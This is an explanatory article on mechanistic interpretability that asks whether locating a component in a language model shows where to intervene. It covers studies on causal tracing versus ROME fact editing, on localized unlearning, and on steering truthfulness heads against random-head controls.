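# Testing whether a located part of a neural network is a good place to intervene

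## What it means to find a component and to intervene on it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are determined by training rather than by a programmer, so nobody knows in advance which part does what. Researchers spend much of their time on localization, which means identifying the component (a layer, an attention head, a direction among the internal numbers) that carries some piece of information or takes part in some behaviour. They often follow this with an intervention, a deliberate change to that component meant to alter what the model does, such as correcting a stored fact or stopping a chatbot from refusing harmless questions.

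Finding a component and showing that it is a good place to intervene require different evidence. A component can carry a piece of information clearly and still be a poor place to change the model's behaviour. This is partly because of how the network is built and partly because of how researchers find components.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text.

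At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and every layer then adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after L layers as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

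Here h_0 is the starting vector, and each bracket holds what one layer adds. A layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

The Attn terms come from attention, which moves information between token positions. Each attention layer has many heads that work in parallel. In each head, one set of weights determines how strongly the current position draws on each earlier position, and another determines what the head copies from there. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a well-known type, the induction head. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", it matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to "sat", the word that followed the first "cat", and raises its score.

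The MLP terms come from feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. The entries of the long vector are the layer's neurons. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

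At the end, the model multiplies the last residual vector by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for directions. A direction is a unit vector in activation space that they take to represent a concept or a behaviour, such as refusal. Researchers find some directions from labelled examples and others with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents activations using only a few of its many units.

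### Finding a component by observation

The linear probe is the simplest way to look for information. A researcher runs the model on texts with known labels (true or false, English or French), saves the activations at one location, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from them, without changing the model. The probe's accuracy on new texts measures how well a weighted sum of those activations predicts the label. Repeating this at every layer or head ranks the locations.

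That accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because a flexible enough classifier can recover anything that the input determines. The usual remedy, which *Excess Separability* (2026) applies to detecting leaked benchmark questions, is a declared control, for instance the same probe trained on random labels. This guards against a probe that merely learns the task by itself, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that a probe recovered a property from a trained network well above chance, even though the property appeared in the inputs as random noise with no bearing on the task. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might reconstruct the word from the ripples, though the pond makes no use of it.

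Comparing averages is cheaper still. The researcher collects activations on inputs that show a behaviour and on inputs that don't, and subtracts one mean from the other:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result, scaled to unit length, is a direction that reflects whatever differs on average between the two sets of inputs. If the polite prompts in one set are also longer than the rude prompts in the other, the direction reflects prompt length as well as politeness.

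Direct logit attribution measures how much each layer's output adds to each token's logit. It works because the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs and the logits are a linear function of the last residual vector (again leaving out the rescaling). A layer's contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of the layer's output with the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure contributions to the difference between two logits, for instance "Mary" minus "John", because a component that raises both equally then contributes zero.

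This accounting is exact, but it covers only what a component adds directly to the output. A head in layer 3 may matter because a head in layer 20 depends on it, and the accounting omits that influence. A later layer may also cancel what an early layer adds. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods with practical uses, classes reading internal states through the unembedding matrix as correlational and rates probing as weak evidence of causation. Comparing averages and inspecting attention weights are also correlational, because in all of these methods the researcher only observes an ordinary run of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) notes that attention shows where information may travel but not whether the prediction depends on it.

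### Finding a component by changing it

Activation patching changes a network's activations. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark.

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of the layer-10 feed-forward network, with the saved one.
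3. Record how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

If patching a component changes the answer, that component has something to do with the difference between the two landmarks. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Components that detect that the text is in English, or that the answer is a place, have the same activations in both runs, so patching them has no effect, however much the model depends on them.

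Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with a specific alternative. The researcher sets the activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model performs. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. To ablate a direction, given as a unit vector v, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation vector h that lies along v: h' = h − (v·h)v.

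Both methods count as causal, and both take more computation than observation because each component needs a separate run of the model. Almost any large disturbance will change a model's output, so both methods also need a random control that applies the same change, at the same size, to a randomly chosen component or direction. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a particularly awkward case, in which a researcher patches correct activations into a run that is heading for a wrong answer and measures the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. A patch that merely damages the model brings the two logits closer together, so the measured difference rises as if the patch had restored the right answer.

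### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can go in either direction, and the two directions test different claims. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives, or comes back, when that component alone is intact. Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores, where M is the model's performance on the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − M(component ablated) / M(model unchanged)

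sufficiency = M(everything else replaced) / M(model unchanged)

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before a component is ablated and 20 afterwards, the component's necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If the model answers 32 correctly when only that component keeps its normal activations, the component's sufficiency is 32/80 = 0.4. The survey recommends comparing both figures with those for random sets of components of the same size.

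Corrupting a component can break a behaviour even when restoring that component in a corrupted run would not recover it, and the reverse is also possible. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit in which a component C depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not recover it, because B is still corrupted. If either one is enough for C, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A alone does not break it, because B is still intact.

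In real models, an ablation can make an important component look minor. When researchers disable certain attention heads, previously idle backup heads take over part of their work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only the remaining 0.3 of the original head's contribution.

Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. In another of their toy circuits, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the pair into a high score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings the answer back, but that activation already contains the result of the head's computation, so "sufficient" here can't mean that the neuron does the job by itself. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) sensibly concludes that necessity and sufficiency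 hold only relative to the interventions and contexts that researchers have tried. For example, zero ablation can show that a component is necessary under that intervention on the prompts tested, but not that it is necessary in general.

### Ways of intervening

A researcher who wants to use a component, and not only to study it, has three main tools.

Weight editing changes the model permanently. Zhang and colleagues write it as θ' = θ + M ⊙ Δθ, where θ stands for the weights, Δθ for the change, and M for a mask that is zero outside the component chosen by localization. An optimization procedure finds the change that best produces the new behaviour, with a penalty for disturbing the model's other outputs.

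Steering leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The vector v is the direction, often a difference of averages, and α is the strength. If v has length 1, the reading along it rises by exactly α, since v·h' = v·h + α. A probe aligned with v will therefore register the change at any strength, even if the model's answers stay the same. Steering takes little compute and is reversible, but Zhang and colleagues warn that finding a workable strength usually takes trial and error, and that steering along a direction entangled with other concepts causes side effects.

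Routing interventions apply only to mixture-of-experts models. The researcher overrides the router and sends a token to different experts. The token's vector reaches the layer unchanged, but the layer performs a different computation on it.

### A hidden state with two numbers

A component can pass every observational check and still be useless as a place to intervene. Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two coordinates, a and b, each either +1 or −1. The model answers "yes" if a is positive and "no" if a is negative, regardless of b. In the data, b agrees with a on 98% of inputs.

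A probe that looks only at b predicts the model's answer with 98% accuracy, and the result holds on new test inputs from the same source. A control with random labels doesn't discredit the probe, because b does carry the information. But flipping b never changes the answer, since nothing downstream depends on it, while flipping a changes the answer on every input.

Comparing averages does somewhat better here, but steering along the resulting direction takes a larger dose than steering along a alone. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common and the disagreements fall evenly on both. On "yes" inputs, the average of a is 1 and the average of b is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. On "no" inputs, both averages have the opposite sign. The difference is (2, 1.92), or about (0.72, 0.69) at unit length. Steering along this direction changes the answer because part of it lies along a, but nearly half of its squared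 length lies along b, which doesn't help change the answer. Turning a "no" into a "yes" therefore takes a dose of about 1.39, compared with a little more than 1 along a alone.

Some other behaviour may also depend on b, such as whether the model adds a safety warning. A dose of 1.5 takes a state of (−1, −1) to roughly (0.08, 0.04), which flips both signs, so an intervention meant to change the answer would also change whether the model adds the warning.

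Direct logit attribution would have been right in this case, because b has zero weight in the output. It would fail in a slightly deeper network, where a later layer could read b and carry its effect to the output.

### Five tests

The example already separates several questions that a single word like "validated" tends to run together. Five tests keep them apart.

| Test | Question | What the result has to beat |
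|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Does the component's activity predict the behaviour on inputs that played no part in finding it? | A declared control, such as a probe trained on random labels |
| Causal | Does changing the component change the behaviour? | The same change, at the same size, to a random component or direction |
| Usefulness | Does the intervention do its practical job? | No intervention, and simple alternatives such as a prompt |
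| Safety | What else does the intervention change, including the model's safeguards and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs? | The unmodified model on the same checks |
| Forecast | Does evidence gathered beforehand predict how the intervention will turn out? | A prediction made without that evidence |

Coordinate b passes the predictive test but fails the causal one. The averaged direction passes the causal test, and would also pass the usefulness test if no prompt worked as well. However, it fails the safety test if the warning depends on b.

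A causal effect can also be real but too small to be useful. Suppose steering raises the right answer's logit by 0.5, while random directions raise it by 0.1. The component has passed the causal test, but if the wrong answer leads by 3, the model will still give the wrong answer. Conversely, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that a feature can stay useful for control after researchers have refuted their account of what it does. But a wrong account gives no reason to expect the intervention to keep working when the inputs change.

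Barez and colleagues cover some of the same ground in their evaluation scheme. Their specificity score divides the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. This makes it a partial safety test, since it covers side effects only on the behaviours included in the set. For steering, they also recommend checking whether predicted effects agree with observed ones. That check is the closest to the forecast test and has the most practical value, because a researcher who could forecast an intervention's effects well would not have to damage the model to discover them. Forecasting is easy in the two-number example, where a dose of 0.5 moves a by 0.36, so simple arithmetic gives the dose at which the answer flips. It is harder in a real network, because later layers are nonlinear and a small dose may not behave like a scaled-down large one.

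### Why a located component looks like a good place to act

Researchers in this area often assume, but seldom argue, that a located component is therefore a good place to intervene. Zhang and colleagues include this assumption in the title of their survey. They treat localization as diagnosis and steering as treatment, and describe localization as the foundation for targeted steering.

The assumption that finding a component shows where to intervene has a respectable basis. Millière and Buckner trace it to a view of explanation on which knowing a mechanism means knowing the parts and interactions that produce a phenomenon, and therefore knowing where one could intervene. Drugs that act on specific receptors and experiments that switch off single genes both follow this logic. The account of causation that goes with this view connects finding a component even more closely to intervening on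 it, because X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. A researcher who has shown that a component is a cause in this sense has already carried out one successful intervention on it.

The transformer's structure encourages the same thought, since it adds together separate contributions that seem individually adjustable. Locating a component first is also practical, because a large model has too many components to try each one, and changing only a small part should leave the rest alone. Sometimes this works. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found neurons that activate selectively for Chinese, set them to zero, and got the model to answer in English.

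The two-number example shows the gap between locating a component with a probe and intervening on it. Causal evidence leaves a narrower gap, because the intervention that located the component is usually not the one the engineer means to use. Patching swaps in an activation that the model produced on a nearly identical prompt. Steering adds one fixed vector to the activations on many different inputs, at a chosen strength, and an edit changes the weights for every input. Barez and colleagues accept that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and they name self-repair by other components as one reason. Experiments are needed to establish how often a causally validated location fails to give that control, and whether any measurement made beforehand can predict the failure.

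## Stored facts: the layers that tracing finds are not the best layers to edit

Factual recall is a convenient case for comparing locating a component with intervening on it, because a fact has a short prompt and one right answer, which an edit either changes or doesn't. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for rewriting the fact there. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place. A year later, another group compared the two methods fact by fact and found almost no connection between the tracing results and how well the edits worked.

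### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The Space Needle", "is in downtown" and "Seattle". It requires running the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saves every hidden state (the residual stream at each layer and token position).
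2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. Meng and colleagues set the noise to three times the standard deviation of such vectors. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one hidden state with its clean value.

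The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability that returns:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.92 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raises it to 0.5, that restoration recovers about 54% of the probability that the noise removed. Repeating the third run for every layer and token position produces a map of where restoration helps.

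Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward (MLP) layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

A hidden state contains what all the earlier layers have added, so a large effect at layer 15 doesn't mean layer 15 supplied the fact. The researchers repeated the restorations with the MLP layers at that token frozen at their corrupted outputs. Restoring an early state now had little effect, while restoring a later one had about the same effect as before. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network respond to the subject by adding stored information about it, and that attention later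 copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

ROME acts on that conclusion. It edits the second matrix W of a single MLP layer, which it treats as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k\* is the layer's internal activation at the last subject token, averaged over texts that end with the subject. The value v\* is an output vector that would make the model give the new answer, say "Paris". ROME finds it by numerical search, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". It then changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

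Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia, records which keys are common in ordinary text, and its inverse keeps the change small for those keys.

CounterFact, a dataset built to test ROME, contains 21,919 false statements to insert, with paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and on 99.1% of paraphrases. The right answer was still more probable on 78.9% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the target answers just as reliably, but the right answer remained more probable on only 10.3% of prompts about similar subjects.

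Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL. Edits carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified, and they took this as evidence that the facts were stored there. However, both results were averages over many facts, so they could peak in the same region even if tracing a particular fact didn't help predict where to edit it.

### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

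In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time. ROME usually edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers, chosen from average tracing results, but many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

The researchers then edited each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

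rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90, because P rose by 0.88 out of a possible 0.98. They also scored edits on paraphrased prompts and checked whether probabilities had changed on prompts about similar subjects.

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to change there than a fact with a weak one. The correlation at layer 6 was in fact slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite score each piece of information explains:

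| What the regression includes | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Choice of edit layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer alone explains 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, and adding the fact's own trace explains another 0.1 percentage points. However, ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Much of the variation must therefore come from the contrast between layer 28 and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain.

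The other measures are more informative because they leave more variance for tracing to explain. For paraphrases, the edit layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance in rewrite score, and tracing added 0.2 points. The result also held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero. It held even for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where we would most expect location to matter.

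Tracing was of some use for editing. Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Tracing results averaged over facts also led Meng and colleagues to a layer where editing works. But tracing couldn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact. Even the best layer on average depends on what one measures. Editing later layers did less damage to the model's general description of the subject, while the other scores were mostly better for earlier layers.

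### Making the edit resemble the trace

Inserting a false fact is a different task from restoring a true one, which might have hidden a real connection between tracing and editing. Hase and colleagues built four variants of the editing problem to check this. They tried each with ROME, with MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over several layers), and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the right answer is "Spain". The table's third column gives the range across the four editing methods, and the last gives the largest gain from tracing for any of them.

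| Editing problem | What the edit tries to do | Variance that the edit layer explains | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make likely whatever the model answers when its subject is noisy | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
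| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely still | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely when the subject is noisy | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

The erasure row is the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help with deleting it. Editing five layers at once, to match the five that the trace restored, did not help either.

Tracing results were related to editing success for fact forcing with fine-tuning. Alone, they explained about 10% of the variance. Beyond what the choice of layer explained, they added 2.7 percentage points when one layer was edited and 3.2 when five were. Fact forcing is also the only variant that uses the noisy prompt. Changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other variants, so the researchers attribute the relation to the noise. Tracing therefore predicts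 editing success slightly when the edit has to repair the same damage that the trace repaired. Engineers don't need that edit, and even for this task an early-to-middle layer was a better choice than the layer with the strongest tracing result.

### Why an edit can work at another layer

Causal tracing finds states that are sufficient to restore the old answer in a damaged run. An edit has to make a new answer win in an undamaged run, and it can do that without changing the old information. Suppose, as a simplification, that layers 16–20 together add 4 to the logit for "Seattle", and that an edit at layer 6 leads to an extra 7 for "Paris". "Paris" then wins by 3, and the rewrite score would count the edit as a success, even though layers 16–20 still add 4 to "Seattle".

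ROME is well suited to overriding information in this way. Its search for v\* runs the prompt through the whole model, including whichever layers hold the old fact, and adjusts the vector until the model gives the new answer. This compensates for the old information without first locating it. Hase and colleagues propose overriding as the explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

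They offer this as a hypothesis but note a difficulty. Later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters. They cite evidence that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers seriously damages the model. Meng and colleagues, however, had cited evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, and had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If that conjecture is right, a successful edit at a layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit.

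The experiments used only short English prompts about simple facts, in two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and traced facts only at the level of whole layers. A finer method of localization might be a better guide to where to edit.

### Removing knowledge from a known location

A poor localization method could explain the failure, since nobody knows for certain where GPT-J stores a fact. Comparing localization methods with each other doesn't help much. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, points out that such a comparison measures only whether the methods agree, and either could be wrong. The alternative is to choose the location first and then train the knowledge into it.

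Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, did this for unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular material while keeping the rest. They used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, and the model had to forget 10% of them. The components were value vectors, the rows of an MLP layer's second matrix. Each neuron scales one row, and the layer adds up the results.

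They first tested three existing localization methods by restricting unlearning to the 10% of value vectors that each method ranked highest, then comparing the results with unlearning restricted to an equally large random selection. One score was the area under the curve of forgetting against retention, which covers the whole course of unlearning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the random selection scored 0.529 and the best localization method 0.525, a negligible difference. In OLMo 2 7B, the random selection scored 0.582 and the best method 0.542. Both models also forgot more with the random selection, measured at the point where each had lost 5% of its general usefulness.

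The controlled experiment then removed any doubt about the location:

1. Train the model on the material it should keep.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random, and train the material to be forgotten into those vectors alone.
3. Unlearn that material by changing only those vectors (the "oracle" condition), or only another random 10% that doesn't overlap with them.

Four unlearning methods, two models and two scores gave 16 comparisons. The oracle condition did better in nine and the random condition in seven, and no difference was close to statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). Each condition had only five random seeds, so these comparisons could have missed a modest advantage for the right location, though probably not a large one.

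These unlearning methods adjust only the final output, which might waste the information about location, so Lee and colleagues also trained the MLP outputs at every layer to match those of the model from step 1, which had never seen the material. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. This supports the overriding hypothesis more directly than the ROME results do, because the researchers knew where the knowledge had been added. However, training only 10% of the value vectors is unusual, and the team leaves open whether the result extends to knowledge that a model learns in ordinary training.

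### A case where the choice of mechanism mattered

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) obtained a contrary result in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They divide factual recall into a lookup stage, in which MLP layers add facts about a subject to the residual stream, and an extraction stage, in which later components pick out the fact the prompt requires and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing score a component by its effect on the output, and the researchers expected this to favour the extraction stage. An edit there could leave the fact available for other components to extract.

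They located the lookup stage differently for two sets of facts. For sports facts, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations and chose the MLP layers over which the probes' accuracy rose steeply. For CounterFact, they found the components that act directly on the output, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned the selected parts of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with the same number of trainable parameters in the lookup, output-based and random selections.

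In the main test, the edits gave 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport. The team then ran three checks that went beyond the original prompt.

- When multiple-choice questions replaced the original prompt, models with edits to the lookup layers gave the new answer far more often, beating the other localization methods by more than 40%.
- When the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, the models recovered up to 63% of the other half after edits based on causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.
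- After the output-based edits, probes in the early layers could still read the original sport with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. After the lookup edits they read it least well.

The probe result is the weakest evidence of the three, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers for these same sports facts, a problem the other two results don't share. The lookup edits' advantage also varied with the task. When the edit changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods performed about equally. On CounterFact, the lookup edits were more robust to multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, but retraining didn't distinguish the methods because none of the edited models relearned much.

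Guo and colleagues found that output-based localization often did no better than training the whole model, and on this they agree with Hase and colleagues. But they disagree with the broader conclusion that localization doesn't help editing.

### Tracing several components at once

Causal tracing usually restores one state, or a few neighbouring layers, at a time, so it can miss components that are far apart and recover the answer only when restored together. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) search for sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that jointly have a large effect on a chosen measure, such as accuracy or fairness. Trying every set is impractical, since even 100 components contain about 75 million sets of five. The researchers therefore replace the yes-or-no choice for each component with a graded one, to allow continuous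 optimization, and add constraints that lead back to a definite selection.

They report that the selected sets have a larger effect on the target measure than sets from earlier methods. This improves localization by addressing one weakness of single-component tracing, but it doesn't show that the sets are good places to edit. A set chosen for its effect on the output may still consist mainly of extraction components, in which case Guo and colleagues' results would predict fragile edits. Testing this would require confining edits to the selected sets and to random sets of the same size, then comparing the results.

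### What would reconcile the results

The studies measured different kinds of success. Hase and colleagues mostly asked whether the model gave the new answer, and Lee and colleagues scored the model's outputs after unlearning. Guo and colleagues also changed the question format and tried to recover the old knowledge. All three sets of results could be right if location matters little for changing an answer, because many parts of the network can override it, but matters more for making the old answer hard to recover.

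The lookup result may arise because the lookup layers are generally good to edit, whatever their role in recalling facts. Hase and colleagues found that some layers are better to edit than others, regardless of a fact's trace. Guo and colleagues compared the lookup layers with randomly chosen MLP components and with all MLP layers together, but a stricter control would use equally large blocks of neighbouring MLP layers at every depth. Another useful test would be whether edits to a layer last longer for facts with a stronger lookup signal there. This would repeat Hase and colleagues' regression with durability in place of the rewrite score.

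Lee and colleagues' design could test the first explanation directly. A researcher would train facts into known value vectors, unlearn them there or elsewhere, and apply the multiple-choice and retraining tests. If the facts came back more easily after being unlearned elsewhere, knowing where they were stored would have practical value even though the immediate scores were the same. If they came back equally easily, the lookup layers' advantage would have to come from their position upstream of the components that extract the answer.

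## Truthfulness heads: random heads can be steered as well

Fact editing changes one answer at a time, but researchers have also tried to make a model more truthful in general by locating truthfulness in particular attention heads and shifting what those heads output. The method worked. With the original edit, random heads did much worse than the located ones, which suggested that the location mattered, but most of that difference disappeared when researchers used a better edit.

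### How Inference-Time Intervention works

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, a small open model from that year with 1,024 attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has several true and several false answers. Their method has four steps.

1. Run the model on each question with one answer attached, and save every head's output at the last token.
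2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and rank the heads by accuracy on held-out examples. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the K highest-ranked heads. For each one, take the difference of averages between true and false answers as the steering direction.
4. While the model writes, shift each of these heads along its direction at every new token.

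Each head's output x is shifted along a direction θ to give x' = x + ασθ. This is the usual steering formula, except that the dose α is measured in standard deviations (σ) of x along θ. The team settled on 48 heads and a dose of 15.

A model can avoid false statements by answering "I have no comment" to every question. The main score therefore multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Fine-tuned language models judge both. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. In LLaMA-7B, with only 5% of the questions available for training, it raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%, and combining the two raised it to 51.4%.

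Li and colleagues found that steering the selected heads in random directions barely helped, and that steering all heads worked less well than steering only the selected ones (35.4% compared with 42.3%). However, their main comparisons didn't include randomly chosen heads.

### The original edit at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) compared the 16 heads in Alpaca with the most accurate probes to 16 randomly drawn heads as a control. They repeated the draw 16 times and tried a range of steering strengths. With the original edit, steering the probe-selected heads produced much higher truthfulness scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while steering random heads often had no noticeable effect.

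This comparison is a flawed causal test because the same activations determine both which heads to steer and which way to push them. If a head's outputs on true and false answers are hard to tell apart, the difference between their averages, which sets the steering direction, is mostly noise. Steering random heads may therefore have failed because the edit used poor directions, even though good ones existed.

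### Finding the best edit for a chosen set of heads

Wang and Veitch's solution was to search for the best edit at each set of heads. They borrowed an objective called IPO from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Each training example is a question with a truthful answer y⁺ and an untruthful one y⁻. With π₀ for the original model's probabilities and π for the edited model's, training minimizes the sum over examples of

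[ log( (π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) / (π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

The logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the balance towards the truthful answer. Suppose the truthful answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and the untruthful one's falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The ratio between them has grown fourfold, so the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.4. The setting τ fixes the target, which is 1 at τ = 0.5 and 5 at τ = 0.1. Because the loss is squared, it also penalizes overshooting the target, which limits how far training pushes the model.

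The edit itself has to stay within the chosen heads. Let o be the outputs of all the heads in one layer, placed end to end, and let W_h be the matrix that carries head h's output into the residual stream. The edit adds

(a·o) × Σ_h W_h b_h

to the residual stream. The vector b_h is the direction in which the edit pushes head h, and a·o is a strength that varies with the input. Both a and b_h come from training. To confine the edit to a set of heads, Wang and Veitch fixed b_h at zero for every other head.

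They also ran the same training without restricting the heads. They call this fine-tuning the whole model, although it changes only the matrices that carry the heads' outputs, each by a rank-one update. This edit far outperformed the original method and balanced truthfulness and informativeness almost perfectly.

The trained edit at the 16 probe-selected heads did about as well as the unrestricted one. But trained edits at random heads often did just as well, even though the same random heads had done poorly under the original edit, so the result is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the probe-selected heads. Wang and Veitch show these scores in plots and give no significance test for the comparison, so the probe-selected heads could still have a small advantage.

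The experiment also restricts only b_h and not a, so the strength of an edit to only random heads can still depend on every head in the same layer, including any that the probes ranked highly. Repeating the experiment with a constant strength, which Wang and Veitch mention as an alternative, would show whether steering the random heads had depended on information from the other heads in their layer.

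### What a successful edit is evidence for

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that truthfulness sits in the probe-selected heads. A successful edit there should multiply those odds by

P(success, if truthfulness sits there) / P(success, if it doesn't)

If edits at random heads succeed just as often, this ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The edit shows that intervening at that location can change the behaviour, but not that the model represents truthfulness there. Training may have overridden the old behaviour, as Hase and colleagues proposed for fact edits.

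Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits, by themselves, can't provide evidence for localization. Their experiment supports this for edits without a random control. If the best edits at random locations failed, success at the chosen location would still be some evidence for localization.

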